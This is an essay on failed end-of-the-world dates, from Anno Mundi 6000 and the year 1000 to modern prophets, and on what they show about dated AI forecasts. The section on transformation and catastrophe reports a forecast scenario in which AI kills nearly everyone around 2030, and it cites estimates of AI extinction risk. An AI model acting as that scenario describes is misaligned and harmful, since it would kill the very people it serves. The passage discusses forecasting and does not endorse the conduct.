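# Failed end-of-the-world dates, from Anno Mundi 6000 onward, as evidence about dated predictions of transformative AI

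## The argument from failed end-dates and the two kinds of prediction it compares

For some two thousand years, people have named dates for the end of the world. An end-date is a stated time at which someone expects the world, or its present order, to end. Under one long-lived Christian scheme, the world would end in Anno Mundi 6000, 6,000 years after its creation. Other end-dates came from comets and calendars and, in the twentieth century, from forecasts of famine. The essayist Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, cites a Wikipedia list with more than 200 entries. Every end-date that has come due is now a lapsed date, meaning that the day passed without the event happening.

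Forecasters now also publish AI dates, each of which gives a year, or a probability distribution over years, for a named AI milestone. Some of these forecasters think the milestone could lead to human extinction, which invites comparison with earlier end-of-the-world dates. The argument is that the old dates all failed, so nobody should put much trust in the new ones.

### The argument as its holders make it

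The argument appeared often in print in the autumn of 2026. According to Andrew Doyle's *Will AI kill us all?* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic early that September and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Columns about earlier doomsdays followed within days.

In *Will AI cause Doomsday?*, the columnist Cal Thomas (2026) reviewed an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* list of failed doomsday predictions. The list includes the supposed Maya apocalypse of 2012, the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, and a hen in Leeds that in 1806 appeared to lay eggs bearing the words "Christ is coming" (its owner had written the words in corrosive ink). Thomas concluded that history gives little reason to believe the latest disaster prediction, though he advised some caution about AI.

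In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) took his examples from statesmen and scholars instead of preachers. One is the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably towards a third world war". Mueller writes that as the fears of nuclear war, of Japan and China, and of terrorism subsided in turn, the alarmists "were left with AI".

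Patsy McGarry (2026), in *In a Word ... Doom*, recalled a 1952 debate in which the Irish politician Seán MacBride said that fast news by radio would probably help destroy the human race. People survived radio, the car, the gramophone and television, and McGarry has "every confidence we will survive AI". The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026), from the same series of columns, appeared in October under the line that dire predictions have accompanied "every so-called dangerous advance". The AI researcher Yann LeCun has likened fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee, according to *the doomers were right*, a blog post of October 2025. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, states the premise that fear of AI follows a string of earlier panics, all of which proved mistaken.

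Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. For centuries people have predicted that the world or civilisation would soon end, and many of them named a date.
2. Every one of these predictions that has come due has failed.
3. A forecast that AI will end or transform the world by a stated year is another prediction of the same kind.
4. So the AI forecast will probably fail too, and people may discount it without going into its reasons.

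Not everyone who uses the record accepts the last step. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), a long magazine essay, takes the moderate position that readers should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately, but that the number of predicted technological apocalypses suggests a common pattern. Thelot reaches a strong conclusion from a different argument. He argues that AI warnings follow the plot of older prophecies, with a fallen world, a tribulation, a rescue and a utopia, and that this likeness makes them "of less concern in the making of policy". But a warning that follows a familiar plot can still be true.

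### A claim about the world and a claim about forecasters

The argument treats two claims as one, though they need different evidence. The first is that events of this kind do not happen. The second is that people who name dates for such events are unreliable, because they keep moving the date.

The relevant evidence for the claim about the world is how often catastrophes of a given size have occurred, what could cause one, and whether that cause is growing stronger. Failed dates add almost nothing to this evidence. The world's survival in 1806, when crowds went to see the hen in Leeds, is no better or worse evidence that the world tends to last than its survival in 1807. A long run of quiet years does support a low yearly rate for any hazard that was present throughout, but it gives no rate for a hazard that has only just appeared. (Nobody would be alive to record the opposite result, a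 complication that belongs to probability theory.) If "events of this kind" includes transformations as well as endings, the claim is false, because the industrial revolution was a transformation.

Named dates matter much more for the claim about forecasters. Thomas notes that the radio preacher Harold Camping predicted the end as many as 12 times, producing a new date whenever one passed. Anyone who had followed Camping through the first eleven had good reason to ignore the twelfth. A secular case is the zoologist Paul Ehrlich, whose book *The Population Bomb* (1968) popularised the idea that overpopulation would bring mass starvation and collapse within the 1970s. By Palladium's account, Ehrlich later helped lead the campaign that spread the theory of nuclear winter. To test this claim for AI, one would want the record of the people who publish AI dates, or of others who used the same methods: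 how many of their dates have lapsed, whether they were too early or too late, and whether they revised before the date or only after it.

None of the three columns by Mueller, Thomas and McGarry names an AI date that has passed. Distrusting an AI forecaster because Camping was wrong requires a reason to think that the two go wrong in the same way. Palladium does offer one. It argues that many people are deeply convinced that large-scale industry ought to end the world, so when one mechanism loses credit, another takes its place, as when nuclear winter succeeded worldwide fallout and global warming succeeded pollution. This may well be right about popular fear, but it is weaker evidence about any particular forecaster, because the fears it traces belonged mostly to different people in different decades.

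### The case against the argument

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, is the argument's most persistent opponent. He also has a stake in the question, because he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, he imagines a doctor warning a patient that nobody knows whether 100 mg of an experimental drug is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens with 250 mg and 500 mg, so the patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that when something is bound to happen eventually, a warning that it might happen now is not a failed prediction just because it doesn't happen now. He applies this to critics who said that safety advocates had worried about one size of AI model after another and had been wrong every time.

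Alexander grants that this defence doesn't work for someone who announces before every election that the winning party will abolish elections, because the chance doesn't rise with each vote as toxicity rises with each dose. Such a person should lose credibility, quickly if they gave the event a 98 percent chance and slowly if they gave it 2 percent. The dispute is therefore about whether AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, as a drug does at higher doses. Alexander thinks it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous. A sceptic could object that the patient in the story dies only because Alexander wrote it that way. The defence also applies only to people who warn that the next step might be the dangerous one, not to a forecaster who named a year with high confidence and was wrong.

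The second premise, that all the old predictions failed, also has problems. Some warnings lapse because people act on them. Palladium lists smog, acid rain and ozone-depleting chemicals among the problems that industrial societies solved, and adds that most wealthy countries mandated the remedies. Mueller quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial's claim that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If so, a lapsed warning may have been useful, unlike the hen's prophecy. The lists are also selective. They leave out tobacco and leaded petrol, which harmed a great many people before the warnings were heeded.

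A failed prediction of the end can still be right about a serious danger. In a speech in the early 1930s, the British statesman Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Mueller sets the line beside the chemical weapons of the First World War, but the full passage in Palladium shows that Baldwin was speaking of aircraft. He was right that something terrible was coming from the air, as the bombing of London, Dresden and Tokyo showed, but civilisation survived. By Palladium's figures, the war killed about seven percent of Europe's people, roughly the share that died in the Thirty Years' War.

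Forecasters who doubted AI progress have also been wrong. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) says that the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted further AI progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The 2022 dispute was about sums such as adding one trophy to two. The models of the day got these wrong, and by Alexander's account Pinker did not expect larger models to do better. GPT-4 got them right, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander chose these examples to win an argument, but anyone who discounts forecasters for past errors still has to apply the same discount to those who forecast that little would change.

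People can also reject an AI date without citing old prophecies. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismissed the idea of extinction by 2030 while insisting that AI carries many real risks.

### The parts of a dated prediction

A complete dated prediction has an event, a date, a probability, and a resolution criterion, which is a test fixed in advance for deciding whether the prediction came true. Many of the examples on both sides lack at least one of these. In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, M. F. Robbins (2026) compares present fears about AI with a sermon of 1014 in which Archbishop Wulfstan said the world was "nearing the end" but gave no year. Morgenthau also gave no year for the war he predicted, so although it has not happened, his prediction has not missed a deadline.

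Some religious predictions are better specified than secular ones. The Taiwanese religious leader Hon-Ming Chen taught that God would appear on American television, on channel 18, on 25 March 1998 (Thomas prints 1988), a prediction that anyone with a television could check.

Alex Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) quotes two predictions about AI that are hard to judge for different reasons. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance at "maybe 20%" that within a year problems with misaligned AI (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) would stop his readers from "going about life normally". His prediction has a date and a probability, but the event could be anything from enslavement to collateral damage from a major war, and people could argue for years over whether AI had caused the war. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance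 that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. This event is clear, but the probability is hard to test. Mueller complains that if everyone is still alive in ten years, those who said 10 percent can claim to have been 90 percent right.

Mueller is correct that one quiet decade could not refute such a forecast. The usual way to test a forecaster's probabilities is to score many forecasts together and check, for example, that about one in ten of the events given a 10 percent chance occur. We cannot test extinction forecasts this way because extinction cannot happen more than once. We therefore have to test these forecasters on their predictions of nearer and smaller events, such as what AI systems will be able to do by a given year.

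### Median and modal dates

When a forecaster spreads probability over many years, a single year quoted from the forecast may be the median date, by which the forecaster gives the event a 50 percent chance, or the modal date, the year the forecaster thinks most likely. Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, points out that when *AI 2027* was published, 2027 was its forecasters' "modal (most likely) year" and their medians were "somewhat longer".

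An invented forecast shows how far apart the two can lie.

| Year | Chance that the event falls in this year | Chance that it has happened by the end of this year | The same, once 2027 has passed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% | – |
| 2028 | 14% | 34% | 17.5% |
| 2029 | 10% | 44% | 30% |
| 2030 | 8% | 52% | 40% |
| 2031 | 7% | 59% | 49% |
| 2032 | 6% | 65% | 56% |

The remaining 35 percent covers all later years and the possibility that the event never happens. The most likely year is 2027, and the median is 2030. If 2027 passes without the event, a headline may report that the forecast failed, even though the forecaster gave an 80 percent chance that the event would not happen that year. The last column divides each remaining probability by 80 percent. The median moves from 2030 to 2032, although the forecaster has learned only that 2027 passed without the event. Some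 drift in AI dates is therefore arithmetic, and only movement beyond it can count as a sign of error or of new information.

### Transformation and catastrophe

An end-date predicts that the world will end, whereas an AI date usually predicts that a capability or an effect will arrive, and any ending would be a further step. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world would be at least comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though the term is contested, as Thelot rightly says. Either could arrive without a catastrophe. Forecasters often predict something narrower than either. In its forecast of November 2026, as Wennerberg summarises it, the AI Futures Project expects that in 2027 a system will be able to match an employee of an AI laboratory.

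It is easy to confuse a prediction of when AI will reach a milestone with a prediction of when it will cause extinction. Pinker notes that Alexander puts the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three and attaches no date to it. He then mentions 2027, the modal year for the milestone. But in the passage Pinker quotes from the scenario, the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, after a period of cures and plenty. If everyone is still alive at the end of 2027, the scenario's extinction date will not yet have arrived. If AI does reach the milestone in 2027, that will not show that extinction follows.

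The older material has the same ambiguity. Palladium and Thelot both stress that Christian millenarians, who awaited Christ's return and a new order on earth, expected the world to become a permanent utopia rather than simply be destroyed. They resemble the optimists about AI at least as much as the pessimists. But their predictions, unlike AI forecasts, had no middle ground between success and failure, because Christ's return would be unmistakable. AI can advance a long way towards a milestone, and change a good deal, without any agreement that it has reached it.

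### Three responses to a lapsed date

People who hold to a prediction after its date has passed, or who doubt it as the date approaches, tend to respond in one of three ways.

Recalculation means computing a new date, as Camping did repeatedly. The nearest equivalent in AI forecasting is the revised forecast, and Wennerberg invites readers to see the two as one practice by opening with the line that the "AI prophets of doom have updated their timelines". They look alike from outside, but the direction of the revisions can help distinguish them. Someone who recalculates only because a date has failed can only move it later, whereas someone who responds to evidence should sometimes move it earlier, before the original date arrives.

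Reinterpretation means claiming that the predicted event did happen, but in another form or out of sight. An AI forecaster would be doing this if they had predicted AGI in a particular year and then, after that year ended, declared that chatbots already on sale had qualified. This is easy to do because "AGI" is vague, but hard if the forecast came with a written resolution criterion.

Withdrawal from dating means still expecting the event but refusing to say when it will happen. An undated probability, such as Alexander's estimate of extinction, counts as withdrawal only if the forecaster had earlier given a date. Withdrawal protects the forecaster from missing another date, but it also leaves others no way to check the forecast.

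## Chronicles and calendars: how Anno Mundi 6000 was set, moved and passed

Harold Camping recomputed his end-date many times within one lifetime, while Christian chronologers recomputed theirs over some eight centuries. The chronologers always placed the end in the year 6000 from the creation of the world, but they moved the date by changing their estimates of the world's age. Historians can still follow these changes because the chronologers recorded their calculations in chronicles, Bible commentaries and Easter tables.

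The figure of 6,000 years comes from two biblical passages. In Genesis, God makes the world in six days and rests on the seventh, and a verse in the Psalms compares a thousand years in God's sight to a day. The *Letter of Barnabas*, a Christian text of the early second century, joins the two and concludes that "in six thousand years the Lord will complete all things", after which Christ will return and judge the wicked. Immo Warntjes's *The Final Countdown and the Reform of the Liturgical Calendar*, a study of medieval time-reckoning, treats this passage as the first statement of the idea. Historians call it the sabbatical millennium, because many Christians expected the seventh thousand years to be a sabbath of peace on earth.

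This reasoning gives the world a lifespan but no date of death. For that, somebody also had to work out when the world began.

### Three hundred years of grace

In the early third century Hippolytus of Rome and Julius Africanus, two of the first Christian chronologers, placed Christ's birth about 5,500 years after the creation. Hippolytus saw the number confirmed in the dimensions of the Ark of the Covenant, which add up to 5½ cubits (2½ long, 1½ wide and 1½ high). This count, which historians call AM I, put the year 6000 at about AD 500, some three centuries after the two men wrote.

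Richard Landes (2000) argues in *The Fear of an Apocalyptic Year 1000* that this distance was the main attraction. Hippolytus introduced his scheme right after recounting two failed prophecies that had started in bishops' circles. A priest with an excited congregation could hardly deny that Christ would return, but he could agree and use AM I to show that nobody present would live to see it. AM I gained credibility whenever a preacher predicted an earlier date and was wrong.

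The doctrine of the year 6000 had served to quiet prophets, but it reassured people less with every generation and eventually gave the prophets their best argument. In 397 Quintus Julius Hilarianus, writing in Roman North Africa, published a calculation of the years remaining. He counted 5,530 years from the creation to Christ's death, which left 470. Of those, 369 had passed, so 101 remained. When the Goths took Rome in 410, according to Augustine, some people believed that the year 6000 had already come.

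### The arithmetic of the counts

Anno Mundi (AM) dates count years from the creation, so subtracting the AM year of Christ's birth gives the approximate AD year. If Christ was born in AM 5500, AM 6000 falls around AD 500.

| Count | Year given for Christ's birth | Subtraction | AM 6000 falls at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM I (Hippolytus, Africanus) | 5500 | 6000 − 5500 | AD 500 |
| AM II (Eusebius, spread in Latin by Jerome) | 5199 | 6000 − 5199 | AD 801 |
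| Bede's count | 3952 | 6000 − 3952 | AD 2048 |
| Byzantine count | 5508 | 6000 − 5508 | AD 492 (and year 7000 at 1492) |

The results can be a year or two out. Chronologers disagreed over whether a year's number meant years completed or the year in progress, and over which day the year began. Landes puts AM II 6000 at 801, while Warntjes puts it at 799/800.

To reach these totals, chronologers added up the ages at which the patriarchs of Genesis fathered their sons, then continued through the judges and kings to Roman times. For AM II, the fifth-century chronicler Prosper of Aquitaine counted 2,242 years from Adam to the Flood, 942 from the Flood to Abraham, and 2,044 from Abraham to Christ's death, or 5,228 in all. Subtracting about thirty years for Christ's life puts his birth at roughly 5199. Prosper's figures go back to the Septuagint, the Greek translation of the Old Testament, in which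 many patriarchs are a hundred years older when they father their sons than they are in the Hebrew text. The Hebrew text allows only 1,656 years before the Flood, so Bede, who used a Latin Bible translated from the Hebrew, calculated that the world was much younger. Under this scheme, the predicted end of the world could move by centuries because of disagreements over details unrelated to it, such as Adam's age when Seth was born.

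The Byzantine count, which Russia also used, took shape after its year 6000 had passed. Believers who used it expected the end in the year 7000, because they thought the world would last for a week of seven days, each a thousand years long, before eternity began. The year 7000 ended in August 1492. The Russian church's Easter tables stopped there, so Metropolitan Zosima of Moscow had to issue a new table for the years that followed.

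### Landes's pattern

Landes noticed that churchmen in the Latin West adopted each count of the world's age when its year 6000 was still two to four centuries away, and dropped it during the last hundred years. He calls the early period the "temperate zone" and the final century the "torrid zone". He argues that the clergy changed the age of the world because the year 6000 had become dangerously close under the old count.

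The replacement for AM I dated from about 303, when Eusebius of Caesarea, a church historian who disliked millenarian hopes, published his lower figure. Jerome translated Eusebius's chronicle into Latin towards the end of the century, but few chroniclers adopted the new count at first. Then, less than a century before the year 6000 on the old count, Augustine and his associate Orosius supported the new one, and AM I almost disappeared from Latin writing. In the surviving western chronicles, the year 500 is 5699.

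Augustine did not want anyone to calculate the date of the end. In about 418 a bishop named Hesychius wrote to him that the hope of Christ's imminent return sustained his flock. Augustine replied that promising the return soon invited disappointment and even loss of faith. He also argued that the thousand-year reign in the Book of Revelation had already begun, invisibly, with Christ's ascension. He thus combined withdrawal from dating with reinterpretation before AM I 6000 arrived. His view became the official teaching of the western church, though by Landes's account many later clerics ignored his warning not to take the thousand years literally.

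The evidence for alarm around 500 is thin. A western Easter chronicle mentions madmen who announced the Antichrist in 493 and 496, which were the years 5993 and 5996 on the old count. In the Greek East, according to Sepp Rothwangl (2015), the chronicler John Malalas moved the year 6000 back to Christ's passion, so that it had already passed. Landes concedes that a reader could suspend judgement if this were the only evidence. His main argument is that much the same things happened again three centuries later, as AM II 6000 approached.

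From the 640s onwards, scribes wrote down how many years remained until the year 6000. In 686 Julian, archbishop of Toledo, proposed a chronology that put that year eleven years in the past. In 703 the Northumbrian monk Bede published a short textbook on time with an appended chronicle, which dated Christ's birth to AM 3952. Five years later he learned that men in Bishop Wilfrid's circle had accused him of heresy, because Christians held that Christ had come in the sixth age of the world and Bede's figures put him in the fourth millennium. Bede defended himself in a letter to a monk named Plegwin. He denied that the ages of the world were blocks of a thousand years and insisted that nobody could know how long the sixth would last. He also complained about rustics who kept asking him how many years were left in the millennium. Sceptical historians think these rustics were badly trained clergy,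 not peasants. Landes replies that badly trained clergy were the people peasants talked to.

Beatus, a monk of Liébana in northern Spain, wrote a long commentary on Revelation. In the version of 784 he counted 16 years to the end of the sixth millennium, and in the version of 786 he counted 14, so his date stayed at 800. The archbishop of Toledo, his enemy in a theological quarrel, claimed that Beatus also preached to a crowd that the end would come on a particular Easter, and that they waited for it fasting and in sackcloth. This testimony is hostile, but Beatus's own sums show that he had the date in mind.

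All the revisions that caught on in the West moved the end later, by centuries. Almost no one there accepted attempts to move it into the past. Julian made one such attempt, and an anonymous continuator of Hilarianus made another in about 469, arguing that the year 6000 had passed two years earlier. The continuator's text survives in a single copy. Landes infers that the clergy wanted to keep the date, but at a comfortable distance in the future. Two failed treatises are a small sample, and treatises disappear for many reasons. Still, we would expect revisions in only one direction if people were moving the date because it was close.

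### Charlemagne's coronation and the years after it

On Christmas Day 800 Pope Leo III crowned Charlemagne emperor in Rome. Many clerics then began the year at Christmas, so for them the coronation took place on the first day of 801, which was AM II 6000 on Landes's reckoning. Landes thinks historians should at least consider whether the people involved had noticed the date. Any chronicler at court could have worked it out. He grants that no source mentions the year 6000 in connection with the ceremony, which he explains by a "consensus of silence" among writers anxious about the date.

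Warntjes finds the connection unlikely on technical grounds. Scholars of the late eighth century, following Bede, believed that the world had begun on 18 March, so each year of the world began in March. Christmas belonged to a different reckoning, based on Christ's birth, and Warntjes doubts that any educated person of the time would have merged the two. Christmas was simply the next suitable feast. Historians have also long disputed who planned the coronation and how far ahead. The dates match to within a year, but nothing else supports the theory, and a coronation that important would have fallen near some significant year in one count or another.

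Better evidence of concern comes from just after the date. In 809 the Carolingian court summoned experts in calendar reckoning and asked them how many years had passed between the creation and the incarnation. They gave different answers at first because they followed different authorities, then agreed on the figure derived from the Hebrew text. Johannes Heil cites the record of this inquiry in *Nos Nescientes de Hoc Velle Manere* (2016), a study of how scholars coped once the year had passed. By Bede's figures, the experts were living in about AM 4761, 1,239 years before AM 6000. Claudius of Turin, a biblical scholar who compiled a chronicle a few years later, told doubters to look up the total in the books of the Jews and believe whatever they found.

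Heil argues that the passing of AM II 6000 pushed scholars towards a new way of numbering years and also turned them from counting time to thinking about what time was. Scholars responded to the failure both by changing the calculation and by condemning fresh speculation, neither of which required them to record that a prediction had failed.

### The case for Easter tables

The rival explanation concerns the date of Easter, which churches needed to know years in advance. They used tables, and the years in a table had to be labelled somehow. A church that changed its table could therefore end up with a new count from the creation without meaning to change anything about the end of the world.

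Warntjes bases this case on the scribes who counted down to AM II 6000. He includes a text only if it uses the AM II count and states or implies how many years remain. Many passages that earlier scholars cited fail the second test because they give only the age of the world. He finds fifteen that pass both, a few of them doubtful, and expects more to turn up in unstudied manuscripts.

About three quarters of the fifteen have some link to Victorius of Aquitaine, who in 457 produced an Easter table covering 532 years. Victorius numbered his years from Christ's death, but his prologue also gave the total from the creation, taken from Prosper's chronicle. A scribe who used the table therefore already had the AM II count and needed one more subtraction to find how many years remained until 6000. For example, a manuscript from Bobbio in northern Italy has a note of 673 between Victorius's prologue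 and his table. The note repeats the prologue almost word for word, updates the total to 5,874 and adds that 126 years remain.

The countdowns also track the use of Victorius's table. They begin in the 640s, soon after the southern Irish churches adopted it, and the last one with a possible Irish origin dates from 699, when those churches were giving it up. In Gaul they stop in the mid-eighth century, as the Franks switched to the rival table of Dionysius Exiguus. Dionysius labelled his years AD, and the standard textbook on his system was by Bede, who included his own count from the creation. The Franks therefore stopped using AM II when they dropped Victorius's table for the sake of a common Easter. Warntjes concludes that apocalyptic fear "do[es] not come into the equation".

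The dates of his fifteen texts give this some support. Eight fall between 644 and 699, six between 715 and 747, and only one, by Beatus, in the half-century before Anno Mundi 6000. If fear had made scribes count down, we would expect more countdowns as the end drew near. Landes can answer that frightened clerics stopped writing because the end was near, so the shortage of late countdowns fits both theories.

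Warntjes acknowledges Spain as an exception to his explanation. Three of the fifteen countdowns come from the Iberian peninsula, where churches used a version of the Alexandrian Easter table that had no running count of years. Scribes there did not need Victorius to prompt them, and Beatus was still counting within 14 years of the date. The Irish countdown of 658 also fits poorly with Warntjes's view that the countdowns were mainly exercises in arithmetic. It gives 141 years to "the determined time of the consummation of the world", so its writer knew what the sum meant, even if he copied it out for practice.

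James Palmer's *The Apocalypse in the Early Middle Ages* (2014) reaches a conclusion close to Warntjes's. Palmer argues that chronologers changed their counts while debating correct reckoning, and that the change of Easter table "accidentally confused experts keeping track of the age of the world". In a review of the book, Landes (2016) objects that Palmer poses a false choice, because a scholar can care about both accuracy and the approaching end, and may care more about accuracy because the end is approaching. He says that work on the calendar intensified near each of the threatening years.

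This objection is fair, and it weakens Landes's thesis. If a good technical reason and a hidden motive can produce the same revision, the revision alone cannot show which one caused it. The same difficulty arises with revised forecasts in any century. One test is whether the technical reason would have led to the change even if no deadline had been near. For the Frankish change of table, it probably would have. Rome had moved to Dionysius's system in the 640s and England after the Synod of Whitby in 664, both to settle quarrels about Easter and both well over a century before 800. Landes's explanation is stronger for the earlier move from AM I to AM II, which has no such obvious alternative cause, since Augustine and Orosius took up Eusebius's figures decades before Victorius attached them to an Easter table.

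### Did Dionysius choose AD to defuse the year 6000?

Dionysius created his system of numbering years in 525 "primarily as a means of numbering Easters", according to the publisher Brepols's summary of *Anno Domini* (2000), by the historian Georges Declercq. In a popular story, Dionysius did so because people feared the year 6000, and he wanted to give them a system that did not count years from the creation. Writers often attribute a form of this suggestion to Declercq.

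The suggestion is somewhat plausible. Dionysius worked in Rome within a generation of the year 500, and some Christians had expected the end five centuries after Christ's birth. A column of years counted from the incarnation would have shown them that the five centuries had passed without the end coming.

Dionysius gives a different reason. He was extending a table by Cyril of Alexandria, who had numbered his years from the accession of the emperor Diocletian. In his letter to a bishop named Petronius, translated in *On Easter, or, the Paschal Cycle* (2003), Dionysius calls Diocletian a tyrant and a persecutor of Christians, and says he does not want to preserve his memory. He chooses "to count the time of the years from the incarnation" so that the beginning of Christian hope will be better known. This reason is enough to explain the change, though it does not rule out an unstated one. Landes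 would say that a cleric who feared the year 6000 would be very unlikely to write about it.

The timing also counts against the story. On the usual form of AM I, the year 6000 had passed a quarter of a century before Dionysius wrote. Scholars in the Latin West had already dealt with the problem by changing to AM II, which Dionysius's friend and fellow student Cassiodorus used. On that count, the year 6000 was still nearly three hundred years away, so Dionysius's educated readers had no urgent fear for him to calm.

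Dionysius also seems not to have chosen the starting year himself. In *The Easter Computus and the Origins of the Christian Era* (2008), as summarised in a 2009 review, Alden Mosshammer traces Dionysius's date for Christ's birth back through the Alexandrian tables to Julius Africanus. He concludes that AD 1 is the year 5501 of Africanus's count, adjusted to the Roman calendar. Scholars had long supposed that Dionysius worked out the date himself and got it wrong. If Mosshammer is right, AD is AM I with 5,500 subtracted. It would have been a poor way to hide the year 6000, because anyone could add the 5,500 back and find that Dionysius was writing in 6025.

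Finally, Dionysius used the AD system he invented only to label the years of an Easter table, not to date historical events, and the table had no official standing in the western church. Irish scholars who adopted the table avoided its AD column, because none of the years it allowed for the crucifixion fitted the Gospels' details about the day and the moon. For about two centuries AD was a heading in a specialist's table that the public never saw, so it could hardly have calmed public fears.

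Rothwangl proposes a much stranger motive in *The Scythian Dionysius Exiguus*. He argues that Dionysius calculated a future gathering of all the classical planets, found one in May 2000, and placed AD 1 two thousand years before it, because an old doctrine tied the end of the world to such alignments. The planets did gather that month, without consequences. This fringe theory requires Dionysius to have computed planetary positions almost fifteen centuries ahead to number a table that ran to 626. It also treats AM 6000 as a threat still to come in 525, and it is hard to reconcile with Mosshammer's finding that Dionysius inherited the starting year.

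If AD dating helped to defuse any year 6000, it was AM II 6000, and Bede was responsible. His longer textbook of 725 taught Dionysius's system to western Europe, and his *Ecclesiastical History* of 731 was the first major work of history to date events by AD. By the time AM II 6000 arrived, Frankish annalists were dating their entries AD 800 and 801. Landes thinks Bede and his Carolingian followers deliberately used AD to defuse the date. Bede disliked the countdowns, and he closed his textbook by copying out Augustine's letter against calculating the end. But his own count from the Hebrew text had already moved the year 6000 more than thirteen centuries into the future, so he didn't need AD to discredit the countdown. AD came with the Easter table he was promoting, and its effect on AM II may have been unintended, though welcome.

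### The year 1000

The AD calendar also had a round number ahead, the year 1000. The original reasoning from the six days of creation did not involve a thousand years after Christ. But Augustine had taught that the thousand-year reign began with Christ. Clerics who accepted this and ignored his warning not to take the figure literally could now read the date of its end off the calendar.

In 736, a chronicler continuing the Frankish history known as Fredegar wrote that 63 years remained in the millennium. A ninth-century copyist, working after those years had run out, changed the number to 263 without explanation. This moved the end from about 800 to about 1000, a clear case of recalculation after a predicted date had passed.

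Historians have argued over the year 1000 for nearly two centuries. In the 1830s Jules Michelet described a whole society that both dreaded and hoped for the Last Judgment, and later romantics added greedy monks who collected land from terrified peasants. After 1871 a more sceptical generation went back to the documents and found that most of those cited as evidence concerned other years, such as 1010 or 1033, or came from later, imaginative writers. By 1901, when the American historian George Lincoln Burr summed up their work, the accepted view was that the "terrors of the year 1000" were a legend.

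Landes has spent much of his career trying to reverse that verdict, and he has some good evidence. The Leofric Missal, an English service book, contains a note that 999 years separate Christ's birth from the coming of the Antichrist. Abbo, abbot of Fleury, recalled hearing a preacher in Paris announce that the Antichrist would come when the thousand years were complete. In the mid-tenth century, a bishop of Auxerre wrote to a colleague about the "innumerable" people who took the invading Magyars for Gog and Magog, the enemies who appear in Revelation at the end of the thousand years. Around the same time, a monk named Thietland counted the thousand years from Christ's death, which meant they would end in 1033. The English scholar Byrhtferth wrote triumphantly in 1011 that the thousand years had passed, proving Augustine right.

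This evidence refutes the claim that nobody knew or cared about the date, but it doesn't show that society panicked. Some of the witnesses wrote half a century too early, and Abbo and Byrhtferth mention the belief only to reject it. Scholars also kept correcting the AD count for reasons unrelated to fear. Landes points out that they first questioned its accuracy as the year 1000 approached, when Abbo proposed a correction that would have put the date four years in the past. But Warntjes counts nine attempts at a substantial revision between the tenth century and the twelfth, and the twelfth-century revisers had no millennial year left to avoid.

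### Arguing from silence

The manuscripts show that scholars moved the date, but they contain little evidence of how many people were afraid, because hardly any ordinary people could write.

Landes believes the gap is deliberate. Clerics controlled the writing and the archives, and they had reasons to leave out failed prophecies. A preacher would want his failed date forgotten, and his superiors would not want anyone to repeat it. In 847 a woman named Thiota came to Mainz and announced that the world would end that year. Crowds brought her gifts, and some priests became her followers. The story survives only because a hostile cleric recorded her disgrace. Landes takes such fragments as signs of many more episodes that went unrecorded. Bernard McGinn, a leading historian of medieval apocalyptic thought, has called this unrecorded millenarianism a figment of Landes's imagination.

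Silence supports the idea of suppression only if it is more likely with suppression than without it. For most of these years it isn't, because writers would also be silent if nothing had happened. Landes therefore needs some independent sign that people destroyed or withheld evidence, and he has one. In 789 Charlemagne issued a decree that condemned a letter said to have fallen from heaven and ordered that such writings be burned and not read. The decree shows that the authorities were willing to get rid of texts they considered dangerous, but not that this letter named the year 6000.

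Landes's thesis also has the weakness that it fits almost any evidence. In 1873 the Benedictine François Plaine argued that missionaries would not have bothered to convert the north and east of Europe if they had expected the world to end within a few years. Landes answers that people who expect the end are often energetic, and that saving souls would seem more urgent to them. He is probably right about the psychology. But if the theory fits both activity and paralysis, and texts that speak openly of the end as well as texts that don't mention it, it is hard to say what a year 1000 without apocalyptic fear would have looked like.

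A comparison between years would be a better test. If the dates caused alarm, prophets and panics should cluster around 500, 800 and 1000 and be rarer in between. Palmer thinks apocalyptic talk ran through the whole period, and that people turned to it whenever invasion, reform or disorder gave them cause. Landes calls this a bizarre way to play down the dates, because it finds apocalyptic belief everywhere in order to deny that it gathered around any particular date. But the pattern Palmer describes is what we would expect if the dates mattered less than Landes thinks. Thiota, Landes's best example of a popular prophet, drew her crowds nearly fifty years after AM II 6000 and a century and a half before the year 1000.

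## Movements studied after their date passed

The cleric who recorded Thiota's disgrace at Mainz did not say what her followers did after 847 ended. Much more evidence survives from the nineteenth century onwards, because believers printed newspapers, counted their members and wrote memoirs. Since 1954, researchers have also joined a few groups before the date and stayed to watch them afterwards.

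### The Millerites

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in upstate New York, took his date from a prophecy in the Book of Daniel that the sanctuary would be cleansed after 2,300 days. He read the days as years, counted them from a Persian king's decree about Jerusalem in 457 BC, and took the cleansing to mean Christ's return. Subtracting 457 from 2,300 gives 1843. Miller allowed for the Jewish calendar and said Christ would come between 21 March 1843 and 21 March 1844.

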